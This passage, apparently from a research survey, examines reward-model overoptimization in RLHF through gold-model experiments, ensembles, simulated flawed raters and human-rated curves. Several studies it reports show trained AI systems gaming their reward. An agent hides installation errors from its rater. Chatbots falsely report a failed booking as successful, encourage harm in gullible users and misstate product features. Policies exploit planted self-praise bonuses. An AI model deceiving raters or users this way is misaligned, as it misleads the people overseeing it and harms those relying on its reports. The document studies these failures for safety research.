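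Optimization can then amplify those mistakes without lowering the gold score. The ideal policy under a KL penalty with multiplier λ gives each answer its starting probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to derive exactly how much true reward is lost when the reward contains an error. The error enters the result as exp(error/λ), so its influence grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

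As an invented example, suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers contain a flaw that raters overrate by one point, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The perfect proxy also overrates the flaw by one point. With λ = 0.5, each flawed answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to an unflawed one, and the flawed share rises to about 7%. With λ = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the flawed share reaches 60%. The gold score rises with the flawed share because the gold model also overrates the flaw. A better proxy removes only the errors that raters would notice, so optimization can still increase the ones they miss.

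The strongest reply is that the shape of the curve will carry over to people, even though the particular errors may differ. There is a good case for this. A limited model trained on a limited number of comparisons will be less reliable on unfamiliar outputs whoever supplied the labels, and optimization will find outputs that it scores too highly. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in a second setting, where a model answers questions using web searches. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the pattern with openly available models. It would be surprising if rater approval rose forever under optimization against a fixed reward model.

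The position of the peak is much less likely to carry over. *AlpacaFarm* reports that the best training settings differ between simulated and human feedback, and those settings determine how far a policy should move. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which tests a remedy on gold scores, acknowledges that human preferences vary more than a model's evaluations do. This reply therefore remains a hypothesis about H, which researchers can test by asking people to rate outputs from many stages of training. It does not extend to R*, because cases A and B have the same approval from real raters, and even a curve that matched human ratings at every point could not distinguish them.

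### When the gold and proxy models share errors

The resemblance between reward models that Gao and colleagues warn about is easy to explain in their experiment, because the gold model and all the proxies started from pretrained GPT-3 models.

Suppose the gold and proxy models share an error s relative to the raters' score H, and each also has an error of its own, so that the gold score is G = H + s + g and the proxy score is P = H + s + p. The shared error cancels in the difference between the models, G − P = g − p, but remains in the difference between the raters and the proxy, H − P = −s − p. If both models give 0.3 points too many to text in a style common in GPT-3's training data, a policy can gain those points by writing in that style without creating any gap between the proxy and gold scores.

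The shared error can come from pretraining rather than the labels. A hundred thousand comparisons cover a tiny part of what a policy might write, and a reward model scores the rest using patterns from pretraining. Two models with similar pretraining will tend to score that text similarly, while a person may judge it quite differently. So a proxy trained on human labels would probably diverge from its raters sooner than the synthetic curves indicate.

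Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much pretraining affects reward models. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each language model, using the same human comparisons but different seeds. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when one of them picked the best of n answers, reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated its picks, while those from other runs scored them significantly lower. This difference persisted in the larger models. Two reward models from different runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

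Those models had the same architecture and the same source of text, so they probably still shared many errors. The researchers found a sign of this when they evaluated their trained policies. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model from the same family, trained on the same human comparisons. When they used a separate model, PaLM 2, to compare the answers instead, they saw more overoptimization, with the trained policy winning a smaller share of comparisons as it moved further from its starting point. The evaluator closer to the proxy had made the results look better, although PaLM 2 is also a language model and may have its own errors.

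*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, reports that reward models also favour outputs of the language model they were built from, regardless of their training data. This preference is small on average, but optimization can amplify small preferences, as the example with exp(error/λ) shows.

Researchers can reduce this problem by taking the gold model from another family. Coste and colleagues used Pythia proxies and a gold model from AlpacaFarm. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise judges small Pythia and Qwen policies with a gold model based on Llama. Using a different family makes G − P a better guide to H − P. But the experiment can still miss a flaw that the raters of both models' training data overlooked, since two unrelated models can learn the same mistake from people.

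### What gold scores can show about ensembles

Researchers today most often use gold models to test remedies for overoptimization, and ensembles are a clear example of what such tests can establish. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that an error in one will not appear in the others.

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes answers on which the models disagree. The invented scores below illustrate these rules for a poor answer that deserves 0.5. The last column is the mean minus half the variance.

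| Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The last two rules bring the score back close to 0.5 when one model makes a mistake, as in the first row, but no rule helps when all five make the same mistake, as in the second.

The remedy worked very well as measured by the gold score. With best-of-n, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization, and ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over single proxies. With reinforcement learning, the same two rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization entirely. The researchers repeated the tests after flipping a quarter of the gold labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The ensembles' gain with best-of-n then reached about 75%.

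The flipped labels make the simulation more realistic in one respect, but Coste and colleagues chose them at random. Unlike blind spots, random errors average out with enough data. A gold model trained on raters who forget leap years would pass that mistake on to all five proxies, and the test would show a rising gold score and little disagreement among the proxies.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit mathematically. Suppose J judges make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is

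σ² × [1/J + (1 − 1/J) × ρ].

With five judges and independent errors, this is 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.6σ², and even an unlimited number of judges could not bring it below 0.5σ². The average disagreement among the judges, measured as the variance of their scores, is

σ² × (1 − 1/J) × (1 − ρ).

Disagreement therefore shrinks as the errors become more alike, and it is zero when they are identical, however large they are.

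They also prove that the judges' scores alone can never reveal a shared error. Adding any pattern of quality across answers to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If five judges each give an answer 0.9, the answer may be excellent, or it may be poor and all five wrong together. Only evidence from outside the group can show which. This is the argument about R* and the gold curve, applied to several models at once.

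Afrin and Shihab also show that random noise in an imperfect gold model looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If the gold model scores an answer too low by accident, every judge appears to have overrated that answer. In one of their tests on real models, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. They measured this against another learned judge, so noise in that judge could account for some of the correlation. When they compared two such reference judges from different families, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so on open-ended prompts the choice of gold model could change which answers appear to be overrated.

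Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges yielded a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Ensembling thus improved the selected answers somewhat, as well as reducing score inflation. But with 32 candidates per question, selection by average score found a correct answer for only 10% of the questions, though about 37% had one available. The policy in this test was very weak, so the exact figures probably don't apply to stronger models.

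Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach the same limit by analyzing the trained policy. They prove that as an ensemble grows to n reward models, the true reward of the policy trained on it approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward model, in which independent errors have canceled. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the average model is unbiased, the policy approaches the best possible one; otherwise it approaches one optimized for the bias. In a gold experiment, an unbiased average is one that matches the gold model G, so success means that the ensemble has learned to imitate G well, regardless of G's own errors.

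Such a test can still show that an ensemble removes errors that depend on the random seed, and it can expose errors that all the proxies share but the gold model lacks. Coste and colleagues found almost no overoptimization, which suggests that these shared errors mattered little in their setting. They mattered more in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained their reward models on human comparisons and reached a more negative conclusion about ensembles.

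Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes in the policies' outputs that ensembles failed to prevent because all the members rewarded them. About 50% of assistant answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summarization policies trained on human preferences doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source text. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

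These changes don't all relate to human judgment in the same way. In the comparison data, lists were about as common in rejected answers as in preferred ones, so the raters showed no overall preference for lists that could explain the increase. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and training exaggerated this difference far beyond anything the raters had seen. The reward models' agreement doesn't show whether people would have approved of the final outputs.

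### Preferences and mistakes in behaviour

Gold scores cannot solve the problem, and Gao and colleagues cite a paper that gives a general reason to doubt that enough human choices would. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows exactly how a person would act in every situation and wants to infer what the person prefers. The paper describes the person by a set of preferences R and a "planner" p, which turns preferences into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

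Their first theorem states that any preferences are compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed actions. In the leap-year example, a rater who picks the answer of 13 days may want the right number but have forgotten 29 February. The rater may instead care only about seeing the working, or may want a wrong answer and have found one. All three explanations predict the same click, so a reward model trained on the clicks fits them equally well.

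Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not favour the sensible explanation, even if the last one seems absurd. It is simpler to suppose that the person has no preferences and merely follows fixed habits, or that every action perfectly achieves what the person wanted. Any sensible account of someone's aims and biases also has a reversed version of about the same complexity, in which the person has the opposite aims and pursues them in the opposite way.

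The theorem does not show that blind spots are common, or that people cannot recognise each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, which they take as a sign that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that an observer has to supply them because they cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Defining R* as what raters would say with full knowledge and unlimited time is one such assumption, since it gives considered judgments priority over hurried ones. Asking a rater again after explaining the flaw only helps if the second answer deserves more weight than the first.

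The difficulty is greatest for questions such as which of two stories is better, where nearly all the evidence is what people say. When an answer can be checked, researchers don't need to infer the standard from the raters' choices. For example, a calendar shows that February 2024 had 29 days, and a researcher can count how many raters accepted the answer of 13.

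## Simulated raters with known flaws

A gold-model experiment cannot reveal the raters' errors because it has no standard apart from the judge. To add one, researchers can optimize a policy against a deliberately flawed judge, which represents rater approval H, and score the same outputs against a separate standard, which represents true quality R*. The raters' error, R* − H, is then the difference between the two scores.

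For the leap-year question, the flawed judge might be a program that always counts 28 days in February, and the standard would be a calendar. If training made answers of 13 days more common, the judge's approval would rise while accuracy against the calendar fell, so nobody could mistake deception for improvement. The experiment would still be cheap to run, but how much we could learn about people from it depends on where the judge's flaw comes from.

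### A weak judge of mathematical reasoning

Mathematics problems have known answers, so a judge's choices can be checked against them. In a small experiment described on an online forum, a weak language model with 1.6 billion parameters wrote many solutions to each problem. The experimenter used a classifier, trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, to pick the best of n solutions, then checked the final answer of each pick. As n grew, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell. Gold-reward-model experiments show the same pattern, but they measure quality by another model's score instead of by correctness.

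A second test asked how much correctness could disappear without the judge noticing. The experimenter selected solutions by a combined score,

(1 − ε)W − εS,

where W is the weak judge's score and S comes from a much stronger mathematical model, or simply records whether the answer is right. With a small ε, selection mostly follows W, but where two solutions nearly tie it favours the worse one. Correctness fell by a large amount before W dropped noticeably.

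The arithmetic explains why. Selection switches from solution a to solution b only if

(1 − ε)(W_a − W_b) < ε(S_a − S_b).

If both scores run from 0 to 1, a switch at ε = 0.05 lowers W by at most about 0.05, yet it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. A smaller ε limits the loss in W per switch and also causes fewer switches, since only closer ties are affected. Halving ε therefore roughly halves the loss of correctness but cuts the loss in W to about a quarter.

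The experimenter calls the setup unrealistic because reward models rarely favor solutions for being wrong, and best-of-n is not the same as training. But an ordinary preference could break near-ties in the same way. If the weak judge rates two proofs about equally and the reward model scores the more confident one slightly higher, the chosen proofs will be correct less often wherever confidence correlates with error.

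A related design trains a policy to find the judge's flaws. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a "sneaky" model learns to write wrong solutions that a verifier model accepts, and the verifier learns to tell them from correct ones. The experimenters don't have to guess the flaws in advance, but the flaws they find are the verifier's and not necessarily those of human raters.

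### Planting a preference in a judge

Most tasks have no answer key, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a second judge as the standard. In rubric-based training, a language model scores each answer against a written list of criteria. The researchers took that score as clean and added a bonus:

biased score = clean score + α × b.

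Here b is 1 if another judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the biased score, so H and P are the same. The experiment therefore isolates the rater's error, whereas a gold-model experiment isolates the proxy's.

In the main runs, α was 0.5 and the clean score ranged from 0 to 1, so self-praise could add as much to an answer's score as meeting half of its criteria. The average gap between the two scores is α times the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.1 means 20% of answers have it. Mistakes by the clean judge do not affect this gap because they appear in both scores and cancel.

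The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were the same 27-billion-parameter model from a later Qwen version. The researchers planted four preferences, one at a time, in two tasks, following instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and answering health questions (HealthBench). They dated the start of exploitation to the step when the score gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs and used the most common result.

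| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio early in training | Exploitation begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | | Not observed |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
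| Health | A fixed format | | Not observed |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurs in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. The policy generally exploited features with higher ratios sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers they appeared in. Self-praise was rarer in good answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The pattern comes from six runs with one small policy, but it suggests a flaw is easiest to find when it resembles a sign of quality.

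Exploitation also began earlier when the bonus was larger. For the word preference on health questions, it began at step 133 with α = 0.3, step 91 with α = 0.5 and step 70 with α = 1. The fixed format spread slowly whatever its bonus, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. When asked for that format, the untrained policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. So a rater's flaw may go unexploited for a while because the policy cannot yet write what would exploit it.

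Exploiting the self-praise bonus made the policy perform worse. On a separate test of verifiable instructions, it scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training with the clean judge, and 23.7 after training with the bonus. On health questions, the bonus lowered the final score from 47.4 to 36.1.

These results depend on the clean score being a fair measure of quality. To test it, the researchers sampled 24 training steps across the runs, and two of them split the scoring of the answers, using the same rubrics and guidelines as the judge. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. The researchers conclude that the clean score "accurately mirrors human judgment".

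That is a reasonable check for careless or erratic scoring, but it compares the two raters only with each other, not with the truth. Suppose an answer about a child's fever gives a plausible but dangerous dose, and the rubric requires only that the answer mention a dose and advise seeing a doctor. If neither the judge nor the researcher knows the right dose, both give full marks and the difference between their scores is zero. A shared rubric makes such agreement more likely because it directs both raters to the same features and away from the same omissions.

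The researchers also had five people label 120 answers for the presence of the planted feature, without telling them which stage of training each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on every one. They had read a definition of the feature first, so their agreement shows that people can recognise self-praise when they know to look for it. It is not evidence about blind spots, because it doesn't show whether unprompted raters would notice self-praise or reward it.

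Automated monitors had trouble without such a definition. A language model that examined a few answers at a time from 16 points in training detected no exploitation in three of the six runs. An agent that could compare early answers with late ones detected exploitation in all six. Many of these features look harmless in a single answer, which is what a rater usually sees.

### Raters who see only part of the outcome

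The bonus makes a judge favour something it should ignore. A blind spot can also arise in a rater who values the right things but sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this case mathematically. Its raters know what each outcome is worth and choose sensibly given their beliefs, but they have to guess the parts of the outcome they cannot see.

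In their main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log of messages. Installing the driver earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also use a command that suppresses the installation's error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r points, because the rater would object if they knew.

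If the driver appears in the log but CUDA does not, either the agent stopped after the driver or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let q be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure. Suppose r = 1, q is 50% and CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The rater then values such a log at −2, midway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure is worth −4.

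| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value to a rater who sees the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The honest attempt is best, but the log makes the concealed one look better, so training on the rater's choices teaches the agent to hide errors. The rater isn't naive, since they already give even odds that a silent log conceals a failure. Hiding still pays because a silent log looks better than an admitted failure whenever 1 − q(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means whenever

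q < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the rater would have to suspect concealment more than 83% of the time to make honesty pay.

A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that CUDA would install only 10% of the time and q is 90%. The agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but the rater now values the silent log at −4.4. An attempt with full logging is worth −2.5, both in reality and to the rater, so training selects it. The agent wastes effort on an installation that will probably fail, just to show the rater that it isn't hiding anything.

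Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that one or the other must occur whenever training on partial observations selects a worse policy than the best one, provided that the same outcome always produces the same observation. The argument is short. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's outcomes and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

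H = R* + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the selected policy has a higher H but a lower R* than the best policy, it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

A learning algorithm that knows the rater's beliefs can sometimes correct for what the rater cannot see. When the researchers gave the algorithm the simulated rater's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four test cases but failed in the one shown in the table. In that case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the algorithm cannot learn from the rater's choices how much they value each kind of success. With real raters, researchers would also have to estimate these beliefs, which differ from person to person.

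Language models learn similar behaviour from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on approval from users played by another language model. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user could not see the failure. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea or to carry on as if it had not tried to book.

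In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made some users gullible and the rest independent, and included these traits in the text the chatbot saw. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly. This would barely change an average over all users. The model often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

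Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but argue that it is plausible for certain minorities of users. This is a fair defence of the 2% result, which requires only that a few such users exist. It is weaker support for the idea that a chatbot could find them, because the chatbot isn't given a description of how gullible each real user is, although users' messages may contain clues. The booking example doesn't depend on such a minority, because no user can see a failure that the interface doesn't show.

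Simulated raters can also be flawed because they judge too early. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), simulated shoppers rate a sales chatbot before they find out whether the product meets their needs. The experiment has an explicit R*, in which buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $500 when $400 would have sufficed gets 0.8. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero, which means the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, though neither did.

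The remedy was to show the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and true value then rose together. This remedy changes what the rater can see, as did the white lines that OpenAI drew for the robot hand. Liang and colleagues also report an online study in which human participants made better choices with the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied. That supports the remedy with human users, though the raters who trained the chatbot were simulated.

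### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can also use a judge that makes mistakes because it is not very capable, rather than one with a designed flaw. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small language models to label data for much larger ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They tested whether the larger model, the student, would copy its supervisor's errors or avoid them.

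They measured the answer as the share of a performance gap that the student recovers:

(student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − weak supervisor).

In one image-recognition test, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student trained on its labels 64.2%, and the same student trained on true labels 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or about 42%. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When students predicted which chatbot reply people preferred, as a reward model does, they usually recovered only about 10%.

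The "true" labels in the reward-model task were themselves human preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict H perfectly, including every blind spot. The other tasks have answers that do not depend on raters' approval, so their results are better evidence about R*.

The student's learning depended on the kind of errors in its labels as well as their number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. Students did much better than their labels when the mistakes were random, but improved very little when they could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. In an extreme case, the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into every question, which made it trivial to copy, and the share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

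A reward model will learn raters' mistakes mainly when those mistakes follow an easily learned rule, such as "prefer the answer that shows its working". Two groups of raters with the same error rate could therefore produce reward models of very different quality, and matching only the error rate in a simulation would not establish which group the simulated raters resemble.

Burns and colleagues note that their weak models may be poor stand-ins for people, partly because a model pretrained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict what people think and say, but hardly at all to predict what a small language model will get wrong. In their experiments, larger student models copied fewer of the weak supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. With human supervisors, the trend could be the reverse. If so, experiments with weak-model labels would understate how often students inherit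 their supervisors' errors.

The second problem is that the strong model's pretraining data probably included the right answers, since it contains people discussing similar questions. Weak labels then only need to bring out knowledge the model already has. Future systems might have abilities that no human text demonstrates, and these could be harder to bring out. The image-recognition test partly addresses this problem, because its student models were pretrained without labelled images and still outperformed their supervisor. It does not address the first problem, since the supervisor was again a machine.

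*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites later work that extends the method, including studies of vision models, debate, ensembles and learning theory. The study most relevant to error structure examines whether the effect survives spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data that have no real connection to the right answer. Such work can show which regular errors a student copies, but not whether people make errors of that kind. Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which schoolchildren of about eight or nine, rather than a small network, would supervise the strongest models.

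The same limit applies to planted flaws. The rubric experiment shows that a policy can find a preference for self-praise worth half the quality scale, and that this takes about 460 to 480 steps under those training settings. The installation example shows that hiding an error stops helping the policy once raters suspect concealment 83% of the time. Applying either result to people requires an assumption about them, either that raters overvalue self-praise by that much or that they suspect concealment less often than that. A hurried rater might find self-praise reassuring, or might find it irritating and mark it down. Showing raters the same answers with and without a self-praising sentence would measure the actual bonus, which could well be much smaller than the assumed 0.5 or even negative.

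## Overoptimization measured with human ratings

Researchers have to show optimized outputs to real raters to learn how they respond. The reference curve then plots rater approval, H, so a fall means that people liked the outputs less, not that two networks disagreed. OpenAI plotted such a curve two years before the gold-model experiment.

### Reddit summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human comparisons, PPO and a KL penalty to train GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens.

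To measure overoptimization, the researchers trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, using KL penalties of different sizes. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit users' own. The share of comparisons that the policy won measures H, and the reward model's scores give a prediction of that share.

With light optimization, raters liked the summaries more. With stronger optimization, their actual preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so choosing among these policies by predicted preference would have tended to favor the ones raters liked less. The most heavily optimized policy had moved 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the policies behind the paper's main results.

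The paper includes eight summaries from that last policy. All eight contain the word "dumbass", a misspelling of "thought" and a closing plea such as "pls halp". For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Stiennon and colleagues describe these summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still convey the rough gist of the posts.

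Any reader can see what is wrong with such text, and the fall in approval confirms that raters did. These are model-only errors, and another test suggests where one of them came from. Adding "What should I do?" makes a summary worse if the post comes from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters still scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time, while a model with 6.7 billion did so about 26% of the time. Many Reddit posts do ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned to give higher scores to summaries that ask for it, and optimization then exaggerated this bias.

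Raters can detect some of the faults only by reading the original post. One Reddit user's summary describes a girlfriend who hides what she does on social networks, while the policy's summary says she is "obsessively snooping through personal stuff". Any rater would dislike the policy's prose here anyway, but a less optimized policy could make the same mistake in clean sentences, and raters might approve its summary if they didn't check it carefully.

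Summarization suits such checking because the rater can see the source. The researchers also took unusual care over their raters, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and dismissing the weakest. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). In an earlier project, raters had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. H therefore depends on who the raters are and how they work.

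Researchers agreed on about 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can create conformity, but the increase suggests that much of the disagreement came from oversights rather than differences in taste.

Two results from this study match what Gao and colleagues later found with a gold model. At the same average reward, raters judged best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further in KL distance. Proxy quality also mattered. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, raters' approval peaked after less optimization and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

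### One pipeline with human and simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* ran the same training pipeline with human and simulated annotators, so the results can be compared directly. The starting policy was a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Annotators compared pairs of its answers to 10,000 instructions, and *AlpacaFarm* trained a reward model on these comparisons. It then optimized increasingly hard against the reward model using PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which trains the policy on its own best-of-n answers. It measured how often annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

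Each pipeline had its own judges. People judged the policies trained on human labels, and GPT-4 judged those trained on GPT-4's labels. For a third, intermediate pipeline, the developers built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from several OpenAI models and prompts, and randomly flipped a quarter of the pool's training labels to imitate human inconsistency.

With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern. With a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results.

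The table also includes two combinations that the developers tested only with best-of-n. Variability is how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Agreement with the human majority | Variability | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13, a quarter of labels flipped | Lower, because of the flips | 0.43 | Yes |
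| Pool of 13, no flips | 65% | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, a quarter of labels flipped | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, but weaker |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% or 68% | 0.10 | No |

A single GPT-4 prompt predicted people's choices about as well as another person would, by either of the paper's two agreement figures, but it gave the wrong shape for the curve. Agreement on individual pairs is therefore weak evidence that a simulated judge will show what happens under optimization.

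The random flips account for most of the overoptimization, which appeared at flip rates of 25% and 35% but not at 17.5%. The developers chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced overoptimization, so the noisy pool's resemblance to people is partly the result of tuning.

If annotators prefer answer A with probability p, flipping a quarter of the labels at random changes the recorded share to 0.25 + 0.5p. An 80% preference is then recorded as 65%, so its lead over an even split falls from 30 percentage points to 15. Estimating p equally well takes at least four times as many labels, so 10,000 noisy comparisons carry no more information than about 2,500 clean ones. A reward model trained on the noisy labels therefore learns the underlying preference less accurately, and optimization exploits the resulting errors.

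This result seems to conflict with the gold-model experiment, where labels without any noise still led to overoptimization. Noise therefore can't be a necessary condition. Both findings make sense if overoptimization depends on how poorly the proxy fits its annotator, whatever the reason. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate a larger gold model. In AlpacaFarm, the proxy had 7 billion parameters and imitated a very consistent annotator, a single GPT-4 prompt. It may have fit that annotator well enough to avoid a visible decline.

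AlpacaFarm's best-of-n runs also covered a smaller range, reaching n = 1,024, or about 5.9 nats, while the gold-model runs continued to about 10 nats. AlpacaFarm's win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 percentage points, which could hide a shallow decline. Repeating the GPT-4 pipeline with a much smaller proxy would test this explanation.

The peak in the human curve is thus partly caused by raters' inconsistency. It is a poor sign of blind spots because random mistakes also produce a peak, and blind spots, which are systematic mistakes, don't necessarily produce one.

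AlpacaFarm also reports human ratings of policies trained in simulation. PPO training on the noisy pool's labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% according to the simulated annotators, but human raters gave win rates of 44% for the starting policy and 43% for the best policy from this training. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt raised the human win rate to 50%, and training on human labels raised it to 55%.

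The simulator is meant for comparing training methods, and it ranked the systems almost exactly as the human pipeline did (a rank correlation of 0.98). A simulated judge can apparently be reliable for choosing between methods but still be a poor guide to whether a particular policy has improved.

### Predicting the start of the curve

Human-rated curves require many judgments at every level of optimization. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proposes a method called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion) to estimate the beginning of a curve before optimizing anything. PACE uses existing outputs, each rated by several people. A developer with 300 such outputs could use PACE to decide whether to generate 1,000 more and select among them with a reward model.

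Let r be an output's proxy score and J its average human rating. PACE gives each output a weight proportional to exp(tr). At t = 0 all the weights are equal, and as t grows, the weight shifts to outputs that the proxy likes. This is the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, applied to a fixed set of outputs. Let d be the KL distance between the new weights and equal ones. (Here d is the distance itself, not its square root as in the gold-model laws.) For small d, the average human rating rises by approximately

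A√d + Bd.

This has the same form as the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues, with A replacing α and B replacing −β. They fitted α and β to finished runs, but PACE calculates A and B in advance from the ratings.

The first coefficient measures how well the proxy tracks human ratings:

A = √2 × (correlation of J and r) × (standard deviation of J).

If the correlation is perfect, A is √2 times the standard deviation of the ratings, which Aouad and colleagues proved is the limit for any policy. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, A is about 0.71. At d = 0.10, the first term then predicts a gain of 0.22.

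The second coefficient corrects for what happens as weight concentrates on the top scores. If Z is the proxy score rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and J̄ is the human rating minus its average, then

B = E[J̄Z²] − ⅔ E[J̄Z] E[Z³].

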